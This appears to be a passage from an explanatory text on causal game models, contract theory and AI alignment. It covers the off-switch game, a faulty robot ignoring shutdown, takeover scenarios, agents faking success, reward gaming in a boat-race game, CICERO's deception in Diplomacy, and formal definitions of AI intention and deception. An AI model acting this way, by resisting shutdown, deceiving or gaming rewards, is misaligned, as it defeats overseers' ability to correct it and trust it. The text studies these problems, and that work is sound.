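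Games make the usual three steps for computing a counterfactual harder. One reason is that an agent may randomise, and its policy specifies only the probability of each action, not the function and noise that produce the action. Hammond and colleagues assume a separate random draw for each policy and each possible observation, so the firm's treatment of an applicant without a degree gives no information about how its draw would have come out if she had had one. This assumption is a convention, because a firm that scored each applicant once and used the score in both cases could have the same hiring rates but give different counterfactual answers.

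The other difficulty is that we may be able to infer from what happened which equilibrium the agents were in, but a pre-policy intervention may change that equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues mostly discard this evidence and solve the changed game from scratch. They also give an algorithm that keeps every policy the intervention doesn't affect, which preserves more of what we know but takes more work.

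### Diagrams compared with game trees

The tree for the job market has seven chance and decision nodes and eight leaves, while the diagram has five nodes. Each additional two-valued variable can double the size of the tree. In their 2021 paper on equilibrium refinements, Hammond and colleagues show how to convert any tree into a diagram that is no larger.

A diagram can also have more subgames than the matching tree. When the job requires a graduate's knowledge, there is a Nash equilibrium in which the firm rejects everyone and nobody studies. As before, subgame perfection doesn't exclude this equilibrium in the tree. The diagram shows that temperament doesn't affect the firm's payoff, so the firm's decision forms a subgame once we know whether the applicant has a degree. Subgame perfection then requires the firm to hire graduates, which excludes the equilibrium. Smaller subgames also make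 equilibria faster to compute.

Game trees can answer some causal questions, but they put all events in a fixed order. If two firms set prices simultaneously, the tree must still list one first, say firm A. We can intervene to make firm B copy A's price, but we can't make A copy B's without building a new tree. A tree also doesn't show which of its nodes represent the same real-world variable, or how one agent's policy depends on another's. Two trees that assign the same probabilities to every outcome can also give different answers to counterfactual questions, unless all the randomness comes at the start.

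Trees are better for asymmetric games. If a firm rejects some applicants immediately and interviews the rest, a rejection ends that branch of the tree, whereas the diagram needs an interview node with a dummy value for applicants who were never interviewed. Trees also suit games where the direction of influence varies, such as when the first of two firms to hear some news sets its price and the other follows. And game theorists have developed many more equilibrium refinements for trees.

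### A ban on separate insurance prices

Hammond and colleagues test their approach on the UK home insurance market. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and then charged them more at renewal. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the regulator, proposed banning separate prices for new and existing customers. It expected fewer customers to switch insurers, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers overall to be better off.

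The model has two insurers and uses data from 2013 to 2018. A policy costs £206 to supply and is worth £296 to a customer. Savvy customers, who make up 72% of the total, can switch at a cost of £38, while the other 28% never switch. By assumption, 60% of customers start with the first insurer. The insurers set their prices simultaneously, knowing each customer's current insurer but not whether the customer is savvy. The ban is a pre-policy intervention that removes the arrows from a customer's current insurer to the two prices.

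The paper reports these results, with the customer's utility in pounds:

| | New customers pay | Renewing customers pay | Customers who switch | Customer's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 | £244 | 36% | 52 |
| Ban | £288 at the first insurer, £250 at the second | The same prices | 21.6% | 23.2 |
| Ban and free switching | £224 | £224 | Not given | 72 |

Before the ban, a renewing customer gets 296 − 244 = 52, and a savvy switcher gets the same after paying the switching cost. Under the ban, the first insurer's customers get 8 and the second's get 46, which averages 23.2 (the paper prints 23.12). Fewer people switch and switchers pay more, as the FCA expected, but renewing customers also pay more and customers are worse off overall. The ban gives an insurer less reason to offer its rival's customers a discount, because the discount must also go to existing customers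 who would have stayed anyway.

The switching rates depend on the weight given to each possible outcome. Firms and customers are assumed to play a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium without randomising. At the reported prices, savvy customers are often indifferent between staying and leaving, so the share who switch before the ban could be 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72%, depending on which insurers' savvy customers leave. Under the ban, it could be 0% or 43.2%. Giving each outcome equal weight produces averages of 36% before the ban and 21.6% under it.

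But most of these outcomes are not equilibria. Before the ban, an insurer whose savvy customers leave at £244 earns £38 from each of the 28% who remain, or £10.64 per original customer. If it charged £243, it would keep every customer and earn £37 from each. Only the outcome in which nobody switches is stable, so the ban can't reduce switching.

The prices under the ban are not stable either. If the first insurer's savvy customers stay, the second insurer earns 0.4 × 44 = £17.60 per customer in the market. It could attract them by charging £249 and earn 0.832 × 43 = £35.78. If those customers leave, the first insurer earns 0.168 × 82 = £13.78, but could earn 0.6 × 81 = £48.60 by charging £287. No pair of fixed prices is stable under the ban if savvy customers always take the better deal, so the insurers would have to randomise their prices. The £224 price is not stable either, because an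 insurer could gain by charging £223.

The case study shows how a ban on targeted discounts could weaken competition, but we shouldn't rely on its figures. The FCA's ban took effect in January 2022, and the paper doesn't compare its predictions with what happened afterwards.

### Forgetful agents, long-running decisions and different beliefs

A game may have no equilibrium if an agent forgets its earlier choices and agents randomise separately at each decision. For example, suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, without remembering its first choice when it makes the second. An opponent guesses left or right. The agent loses 2 if its choices differ. If they match, it loses 1 if the opponent guesses correctly and wins 1 otherwise.

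If the agent always goes left or always goes right, the opponent guesses correctly, so the agent would do better by switching. If it tosses a separate coin for each choice, it loses 2 half the time and would do better by always choosing the direction the opponent guesses less often. No other pair of independent probabilities gives an equilibrium either. But there is an equilibrium in which the agent tosses one coin at the start and follows it for both choices, while the opponent also guesses at random.

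Hammond and colleagues show that an equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision always exists under *sufficient recall*. This condition, which is less demanding than perfect memory, requires that no agent has a loop of strategic relevance among its own decisions. In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox and colleagues (2023) handle forgetful agents by letting them randomise over complete plans and by using correlated equilibria.

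A separate extension deals with decisions that repeat over time. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) starts with a consumer who divides her money between two periods. She can't spend more than she has, so the model needs constraints on decisions, which earlier causal influence models lacked. The model also allows inputs with no specified distribution, such as her opening balance, so that one model's output can become another's input. Only her savings link the two periods, so we can work out the second period first, in which she spends whatever is left, and then choose how much she saves in the first.

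A structural causal decision process repeats such a model, and the weight on future payoffs can vary over time. It can also include how an agent forms its memories and the resources that remembering takes. So far the framework covers only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave games to future work.

*Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) drops the assumption that every agent knows the true game. Agents can disagree about which game they are playing and about what the others believe. One of the paper's examples is an AI system undergoing an evaluation. Such disagreements also matter in the job market. If the firm wrongly believes that the government has sent everyone to university, it rejects all graduates, and a hard worker who doesn't know the firm believes this pays for a degree that can't get her a job.

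## Principals, agents and contracts

In the games so far, the payoffs were fixed before anyone moved. Contract theory is the study of what payoffs one player should set for another. The *principal* sets the terms and the *agent* acts under them, as an employer and an employee do. The designer of an AI system is like a principal, because she chooses what to reward but can't see everything the system does.

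If the principal could see everything, she could pay for the action she wanted. *Hidden action*, or moral hazard, means she sees a result but not what the agent did to produce it. *Hidden information*, or adverse selection, means the agent knows something relevant before agreeing to the terms, such as how costly the work will be. In an influence diagram, each is a missing information link into the principal's decision.

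### Paying for hidden effort

Suppose a success is worth 12 to the principal. The agent succeeds 40% of the time without effort and 80% of the time with effort, which costs it 2. The principal sees only whether the project succeeded, and pay can't be negative. She offers a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. To induce effort, the bonus has to meet two conditions:

- The **participation constraint** requires that the agent do at least as well by taking the job as by refusing it: 0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.
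- The **incentive-compatibility constraint** requires that the agent do at least as well with effort as without: 0.8b − 2 ≥ 0.4b.

A bonus of 2.5 satisfies the participation constraint, but incentive compatibility requires a bonus of 5. With a bonus of 5, the principal keeps 0.8 × (12 − 5) = 5.6 on average. The agent receives an average of 4, which is 2 more than its effort costs, so their combined gain is 7.6. Without a bonus, the agent makes no effort and the principal gets an average of 0.4 × 12 = 4.8, so she is better off paying the bonus.

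The agent's surplus of 2 is called an *agency rent*. A principal who could see effort would pay exactly 2 for it and keep 7.6 on average. A principal who could impose fines would do equally well by paying 3 for success and charging 2 for failure. The principal could also sell the project to the agent for 7.6 and let it keep the proceeds. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) notes that such a sale requires an agent that has enough money and doesn't mind risk.

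Rents can also prevent worthwhile work. If success were worth only 8, effort would still add 3.2 at a cost of 2. But the principal would keep 2.4 after paying the bonus, compared with 3.2 if she offered no bonus, so she would not offer one.

Hidden information has a similar effect. Suppose the principal can now see effort, but effort costs half of all agents 2 and the other half 4, and only the agent knows which. Effort adds 4.8 to the value of the project, as in the original example. If she offers 4 for it, every agent accepts and she gains 0.8 from each. If she offers 2, only the low-cost half accept, but she gains 2.8 from each of them, an average of 1.4 across all agents. She therefore offers 2, and the high-cost agents make no effort even though it would add more value than it costs them.

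### Paying for what can be measured

Most jobs involve several tasks, and some are easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that pay for a measurable task should account for its effect on effort at tasks that nobody can measure. Sometimes the best contract rewards the measurable task less than it could, or not at all. In their example, as Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recount it, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends more time preparing pupils for tests and less on goals such as creative problem-solving, so the school may do better to pay her a fixed salary.

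Suppose the teacher works 10 hours a week and doesn't mind how she divides them. The first 5 hours on each activity are worth 2 per hour to the school, and further hours are worth 1. On a fixed salary, she is willing to split her time evenly, as the school asks, and her work is worth 20. Any bonus for test scores, however small, leads her to spend all 10 hours on test preparation, and the value of her work falls to 15. Even if the bonus cost the school nothing, it would have to induce more than 5 extra hours of work to leave the school better off.

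The instrumental control criterion finds variables that an agent has a reason to influence, whereas the multitask result concerns what an agent will neglect. A teacher rewarded for test scores may neglect creativity without having any reason to suppress it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars, where a designer can easily reward a quick arrival but not consideration for other drivers. The designer may need to weaken the reward for speed to get any consideration.

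### Contracts with gaps

A *complete contingent contract* specifies the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Economists and lawyers have long recognised that people can rarely write one. The parties fail to foresee some situations, find others too costly to draft for, and leave out facts that a court couldn't verify. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Sometimes the parties deliberately leave a gap and plan to renegotiate when they know more.

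Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for much the same reasons as contracts. For example, OpenAI rewarded a program for the points it scored in a boat-racing game, and the program circled around the targets without finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should treat misspecified rewards as routine and look for the best imperfect reward, just as economists look for the best incomplete contract.

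People manage with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A human mover with the same contract will walk around the vase, because she expects to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will also need to consult norms from outside their reward functions. A fixed rule against breaking things wouldn't be enough, since breaking the vase might be justified if the boxes hold medical equipment that somebody urgently needs. This is a research agenda, not a method. Language models now contain a great deal of information about such norms, but a designer would still have to give an AI system reasons to follow them, as the human mover has.

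When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone must have the authority to decide what to do. One standard result is that ownership should go to the party whose decisions matter more in these situations, which may mean selling the firm to the agent. The equivalent for an AI system would be to give it the principal's whole objective. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest, for instance, that a social network might reward its photo-tagging system for advertising revenue and good publicity as well as for accurate tags. In a causal graph, however, a broader reward adds paths from the system's decisions to its utility, so a tagger rewarded for good publicity would have an incentive to influence the press.

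Aghion and Tirole showed that an agent has less reason to gather information if the principal knows enough to overrule it. A principal may therefore do better by staying uninformed. This complicates human oversight of AI, which depends on informed overseers.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot would let a human overrule it. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Both want whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows what the action is worth.

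Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth +2 and 0.3 to it being worth −3, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5. If the human always decides correctly, deferring to her has an expected value of 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, because she stops the action whenever it would be harmful. The difference of 0.9 is the value of the information in her decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

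If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring gives

$$1.4(1-e) - 0.9e = 1.4 - 2.3e,$$

which is less than 0.5 once she errs in more than about 39% of cases. A more confident robot tolerates fewer errors. If it were 99% sure that the action was worth +2, it would stop deferring once she erred in more than 1.5% of cases. This is sometimes what we want, as in the paper's example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool.

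People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The paper therefore also considers a human whose chance of allowing the action, π, rises smoothly with its value. If the robot's belief about that value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\dot{\pi}] - |\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here $\dot{\pi}$ is the rate at which π rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore more attractive when the robot is less certain and when the human's choices follow the action's value more closely. Normal distributions and this model of human error are typically unrealistic, so *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of error.

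A designer might try to keep a robot deferential by making it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that this makes the robot less useful, especially if it has many actions to choose from.

### Objections to the off-switch result

The argument assumes that the robot and the human share a payoff, that asking doesn't reduce it, and that they interact only once. It also assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are sound, that the human knows everything relevant, and that her decision is the robot's only source of information about those preferences. In the example above, the robot would act without asking if asking reduced the payoff by more than 0.9.

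Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, drops the assumption that the robot's beliefs are sound. A risky action is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50 to the human, and a safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot value the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever the human says, so it ignores an instruction to shut down. In the 5% of cases where the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, the human loses 50. Even if she got 2 in every other case, her average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6.

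If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can get an average payoff of 0.9 by recommending the safe action and shutting down any robot that disobeys. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations where the button works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't help either, because a large enough reward makes even a correctly programmed robot shut down. Carey's objection seems to me the most serious, because an off switch is meant for cases where the robot's other safeguards have failed, and its beliefs are one of those safeguards.

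Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, keep the robot's beliefs sound but let each side know something the other doesn't. An AI assistant has code for deleting files, which works on either the old or the new version of an operating system. The human knows which version she has, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

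| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human does best to allow the code only on the new version, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and shares its goals. Garber and colleagues also show that giving the human more information can lead the assistant to defer less often.

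*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes extra utilities that guarantee deference in an adapted version of this game. One penalises any first move that permanently removes later options.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn what the action is worth, and decide for itself. In the first example, this would also earn 1.4, which is more than it would earn by deferring to a human who sometimes errs. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an AI might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring would reveal the human's actual preferences.

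### Where the analogy with employment breaks down

Employees have their own goals, and pay gives them a reason to serve their employer's, whereas the designer of an AI system shapes its goals directly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore see no inherent conflict between human and robot, only the difficulty of specifying the right reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reply, in effect, that a conflict begins once a system has been trained on an imperfect reward.

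Pay also differs, because its nearest equivalent in training is the reward, a number that costs the designer nothing. She could set the bonus at 5 or 5,000 and still keep the full value of a success. She also faces no participation constraint, because a system in training can't turn down the job. She therefore pays no agency rent and no longer has a reason to forgo worthwhile effort. But she still has to make the intended behaviour score highest using only what she can measure, so the multitask result and the theory of incomplete contracts apply to AI better than the bonus calculation does.

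After training, a bonus affects an AI system's behaviour only if it serves the system's goals. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson suggest that computing power could replace wages. That would work for a system with its own uses for computing power, but a designer might prefer not to build such a system.

### Are more capable agents worse for their principals?

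The AI researcher Paul Christiano has described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, some of them seek influence, and people gradually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that research on agency problems doesn't support this fear, because economists usually model agents as perfectly rational and still find only modest rents and failures. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with less capable ones.

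The earlier contract shows that the disagreement depends on the kind of capability. Suppose a more capable agent's effort raises the chance of success to 0.9 instead of 0.8. The necessary bonus falls to 4, the principal keeps 7.2 instead of 5.6, and the agent's rent falls from 2 to 1.6. This kind of capability helps the principal, as Hanson expects.

Now suppose that greater capability instead lets the agent fake a success at a cost of 1. The agent then does better by faking than by honest effort, whatever the bonus. If the principal knows this, they offer no bonus and get 4.8. If they don't, they offer a bonus of 5, pay it for a worthless fake, and end up with −5.

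Carlier and Davidson argue that existing research barely covers the second kind of principal. Most models assume that she knows every action open to the agent, which rules out accidents of this kind. After a long search and conversations with economists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They also doubt that new models would help much, because assuming that the principal has overlooked a harmful action almost directly implies that she gets hurt.

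Hanson replied that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, and economists still find it useful. He added that ordinary employers are often unaware of what their agents can do, so economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if it caused many serious failures. This argument provides some evidence about ordinary agents, but weaker evidence about agents whose options go far beyond what their principals can imagine.

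Carlier and Davidson also report that Christiano's scenario doesn't need unusually large rents. AI systems could earn ordinary rents, accumulate influence, and use it later in ways that no contract covers. When Wei Dai, a commenter, asked why imperfect monitoring should produce rents at all, they changed "will" to "could". They suggested that near-perfect competition between agents would eliminate rents, but it would not do so in the contract above, because a rival who offered to work for a bonus of 4 would have no reason to make an effort. The rent in that contract exists because effort is hidden and pay cannot be negative.

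Researchers also disagree about enforcement. Most models assume that courts will enforce a contract, but Stuart Armstrong objected that institutions might not be able to control advanced AI. One commenter answered that people will delegate to AI by setting its motivations, and that such a contract enforces itself. This answer works only if the designer has given the AI the motivations she intended.

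Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model a designer who gives an agent a fixed objective that scores outcomes rather than actions and only approximates what she wants. They compare two baselines. A policy chosen without knowledge of the world or her preferences is useless but mostly harmless, such as an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable agent pursuing an arbitrary objective may rearrange the world in ways that destroy nearly everything she values. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value to her falls below a threshold set between the values of these two baselines.

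Under these conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about her preferences. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable. The result contradicts any general claim that smarter agents are no more dangerous. But it assumes that most outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present and that the designer never revises the objective, whereas the monarch in Hanson's example can dismiss a bad adviser.

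### Principal-agent models of deployed systems

Much of the 2026 work on deployed agents is conceptual. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) applies the economics and common law of agency to systems that carry out tasks online. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that hidden information arises whenever a person or another model delegates to a language model. It also argues that recent terms for AI scheming, such as "covert subversion", describe problems that economists have already defined.

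*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes something closer to an employment contract for personal assistants that keep their memory over time. The user would adjust an assistant's model size, thinking time and permissions according to its verified performance. Su tested parts of the idea in 240 runs with two language models and 60 tasks. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. A policy that allocated more resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. At that price, success per unit of cost improves only if the success rate would otherwise be below about 21% (1/4.8).

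These runs don't show that the models worked harder to earn resources, since a larger model or more thinking time would improve results without any change in motivation. The paper's broader results come from a simulation of 3,000-task workloads. In it, the full scheme raised the return on resources from 7.09 to 16.67 and cut the rate of gaming from 33.3% to 11.5%. But Su wrote the simulated agents' responses to incentives into the program, so these figures show what the scheme would achieve if real assistants responded the same way. Nobody has yet tested the scheme in a live product.

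An earlier experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023) did find a conflict between principal and agent. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principals' objectives in a simple online shopping task. Both models are now old, and the conflict came from values they had acquired in training, which users had not set and could not have changed by offering a wage.

The theory needs less adjustment when the agent is a company, because a company cares about money and can refuse the job. Some providers charge for a language model by the length of its output, and a customer may not be able to tell which model produced the text. The provider then has a reason to substitute a cheaper model. Su describes work by Saig and colleagues on contracts that remove this incentive.

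## Intention and deception

A provider that bills for an expensive language model while running a cheaper one may be cheating its customers, or an engineer may have misconfigured a server. The customers get the same text either way. Whether the provider deceived them depends on what it intended and believed, and intention and belief are contentious concepts when applied to AI systems. Some researchers have therefore defined intention, belief and deception by how an agent's choices would change in different circumstances. Others prefer definitions of deception that don't require intention.

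### What an agent intends

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes that an agent intends an outcome of its action when some other action would be just as good for it if the outcome were certain to follow from that action too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends the payout. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

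An agent can intend the means to its goal as well as the goal itself. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and to stay switched on, because it could skip either step if that step's result were guaranteed. This test is narrower than some legal ideas of intent, under which a person who blows up a plane for the insurance money also indirectly intends to kill the passengers.

The formal definition compares the policy π that the agent follows with an alternative π̂. A *setting* is one assignment of values to all the noise terms. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y, in a set of settings W, if

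$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U_{Y_{\pi|W}}].$$

On the right side of the inequality, the agent follows π̂, but in the settings W the variables in Y take the values they would have had under π. To exclude side effects, Y and W must also be minimal, which means that the inequality fails if we remove anything from them.

Suppose one number changes in the click table of the recommender that chooses between calm and polarising posts, so that users with stirred opinions click on calm posts 60% of the time instead of 40%. The recommender still shows the polarising post, because it gets 0.6 clicks per user and the calm one gets 0.3. If opinions were going to be stirred anyway, the calm post would also get 0.6. The recommender therefore intends to stir opinions, but only those of users with noise numbers 4 to 6. Users with numbers 1 to 3 would click on a calm post even with a moderate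 opinion, and those with numbers 7 to 10 never click on either post.

The answer changes with the original table, where the calm post would get only 0.4 clicks even if opinions were stirred anyway, so the recommender would still prefer the polarising one. By the definition, it doesn't intend to stir opinions, although two thirds of its clicks depend on doing so. We can reverse this verdict by drawing the graph in more detail, with a node for the post's tone between the post and the click. The calm post would do as well as the polarising one if both a stirred opinion and a provocative tone were certain, but not if only one of them were, so the recommender now intends both. Ward and colleagues allow for joint reasons like these, as when someone gives to charity for several benefits, none of which would be enough alone. But the example shows that a verdict about intention can depend on which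 variables the modeller includes.

### Causes and incentives

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Roughly, this means that both the decision and the outcome happened, and that the outcome would not have happened under some other decision, perhaps with certain other variables held at their actual values.

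Whether an agent intends an outcome depends on the agent's own model. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. On the way, he nervously loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but in his model the pedestrian was somebody else, so he didn't intend to kill his uncle this way.

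The theorem also implies that an agent can't intend an outcome it can't affect. A video recommender may get credit for users who fall asleep with the app running, but it doesn't intend this if none of its policies affects who falls asleep. An earlier definition by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner gets this case wrong because it picks out the best possible outcome, even if the agent can't bring it about.

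Intention and instrumental control incentives share a graphical criterion, which is a directed path from the decision through the variable to a utility. However, a particular model can have one without the other. The recommender with the original click table has an instrumental control incentive on opinion but, in the simpler graph, no intention to influence it. An incentive is a property of every optimal policy, whereas an intention belongs to the policy the agent actually follows, which may not be optimal.

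### Reading intention from behaviour

An AI system's model of the world is hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, which checks whether the agent changes its policy when the outcome is fixed. The test agrees with the first definition if the agent responds optimally to every intervention and chooses its policy over the alternative only when it gains by doing so.

They first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent, trained only on levels with the coin at the far right, carried on to the end of the level even when researchers put the coin directly in front of it, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course for the coin.

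The language-model tests used GPT-4, a model from 2023. When a user asked whether someone who might be having a heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call the emergency services. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. In another test, the researchers told it to make the user say "banana". It stopped trying once the user had said the word, but not when the user said "apple" instead.

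The test went wrong in a third case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the added sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness. Either way, the intervention changed more than the outcome it was supposed to hold fixed. Each of these demonstrations used a single conversation, so we can't tell from them how often the method works.

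### Three conditions for deception

In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt use intention to define deception. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
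3. S does not believe φ.

Belief is also defined in terms of behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false. If the agent would act the same way in both cases, it has no belief about φ under this definition.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a small war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It defends or retreats. The target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The target wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 if the target doesn't attack, and another 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. In one Nash equilibrium, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only after a retreat.

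| Signaller's policy | Target's policy | Signaller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always defend | Attack after a retreat | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | Attack after a retreat | 2.8 |
| Honest | Never attack | 3.0 |

The last row shows that the signaller would be happy to act honestly if the target were certain not to attack. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack, which meets the first condition. When the signaller is weak, the target holds back, as it would after seeing a strong signaller, but it would have attacked if it had seen the weakness. The target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong. The signaller defends in either case, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong. All three conditions hold, so a weak signaller always deceives the target.

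### Hard cases

A weak signaller that defends is bluffing, which shows a problem with inferring belief from behaviour. In this equilibrium, the target knows that weak signallers also defend, and it correctly estimates a 10% chance that it is facing one. Holding back is a sensible gamble, but the definition treats it as a belief that the signaller is strong. A target with accurate probabilities therefore counts as deceived whenever the signaller turns out to be weak. The definition also ignores whether the players have agreed to a game that allows bluffing.

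*Honest error* is less of a problem. Suppose the signaller reads its own strength from a gauge and defends only when the gauge shows "strong". If the gauge is faulty, the signaller may mislead the target, but it believes what it signals, so it does not meet the third condition. That condition requires only that the sender lack the belief, so a salesman who doesn't know whether his claim is true can still deceive a customer with it.

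*Misleading truths* count as deception, because none of the conditions requires the sender to say something false. A woman selling a car with a bad gearbox may truthfully say that no previous owner ever complained, without mentioning that she is the only owner the car has had. If the buyer concludes that the car is sound and buys it, she has deceived him.

Deception requires the target to have a false belief. If a spy reveals that the signaller is weak, the target attacks and has not been deceived. To catch failed attempts, an evaluator needs to look at the signaller's own model, in which the deception succeeds.

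The definition can also be too broad, because it requires the sender to cause the target's decision but not the false belief. Suppose a shop offers an honest discount on sunscreen, and a customer buys some because he wrongly expects sun tomorrow. The shopkeeper has seen the forecast and expects rain. She did nothing to make him expect sun, but the three conditions are still met, because she intended the sale, he acted on a false belief, and she didn't share that belief.

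### Training an agent not to deceive

In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents. They trained the signaller with a very simple form of reinforcement learning, against a target with a fixed policy, and compared three methods. The baseline was ordinary training. The second method used a path-specific objective, which removes the arrow from the signaller's decision to the target's. The third, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be safe. Whenever training finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible setting and adopts the new policy only if it passes.

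Another example, besides the war game, is a betting game. The signaller sees a number (0, 1 or 2) and makes a report, and the target bets on the number after seeing only the report. The signaller earns something when the bet is correct, but one time in ten it can earn more if the target bets on the next number up. An unrestrained signaller lies in those cases. The target still benefits from believing the report, because it is right 90% of the time and a guess would be right only a third of the time.

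| Method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Optimal but deceptive | Optimal but deceptive |
| Path-specific objective | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

The path-specific objective fails in the betting game because the signaller can only earn anything by influencing the target. Removing its influence prevents it from lying, but also from telling the target anything useful.

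Each game lasts a single step and is small enough to work out the best policies by hand. Checking every setting would soon become impractical in a larger problem, and the designer must already have a safe policy. The experiment shows that a program can apply the definition, but not that the definition is right or that the method would work for a language model.

### Definitions without intention

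Researchers often study deception without formally defining it. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals. They argue that the risk depends on whether it shows patterns of behaviour that we would call deceptive in a person. One of their examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play the alliance game Diplomacy and tried to make honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England help with its defence. Other examples include bluffing in poker and sycophancy, the tendency of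 chatbots to agree with their users.

A later survey, also called *AI Deception*, by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), gives a more formal definition. A signal is deceptive if the receiver's resulting action benefits or could benefit the sender, the action is rational given what the receiver believes, and that belief differs from the sender's. The receiver's belief may be true. Suppose a navigation system wrongly concludes that a bridge is closed, but tells a driver it is open because that serves its objective. The driver correctly believes that the bridge is open. This is deception under the survey's definition but not under the three causal conditions, which require a falsehood. The survey's definition does not require intention, but to apply it we still need to know what the sender believes.

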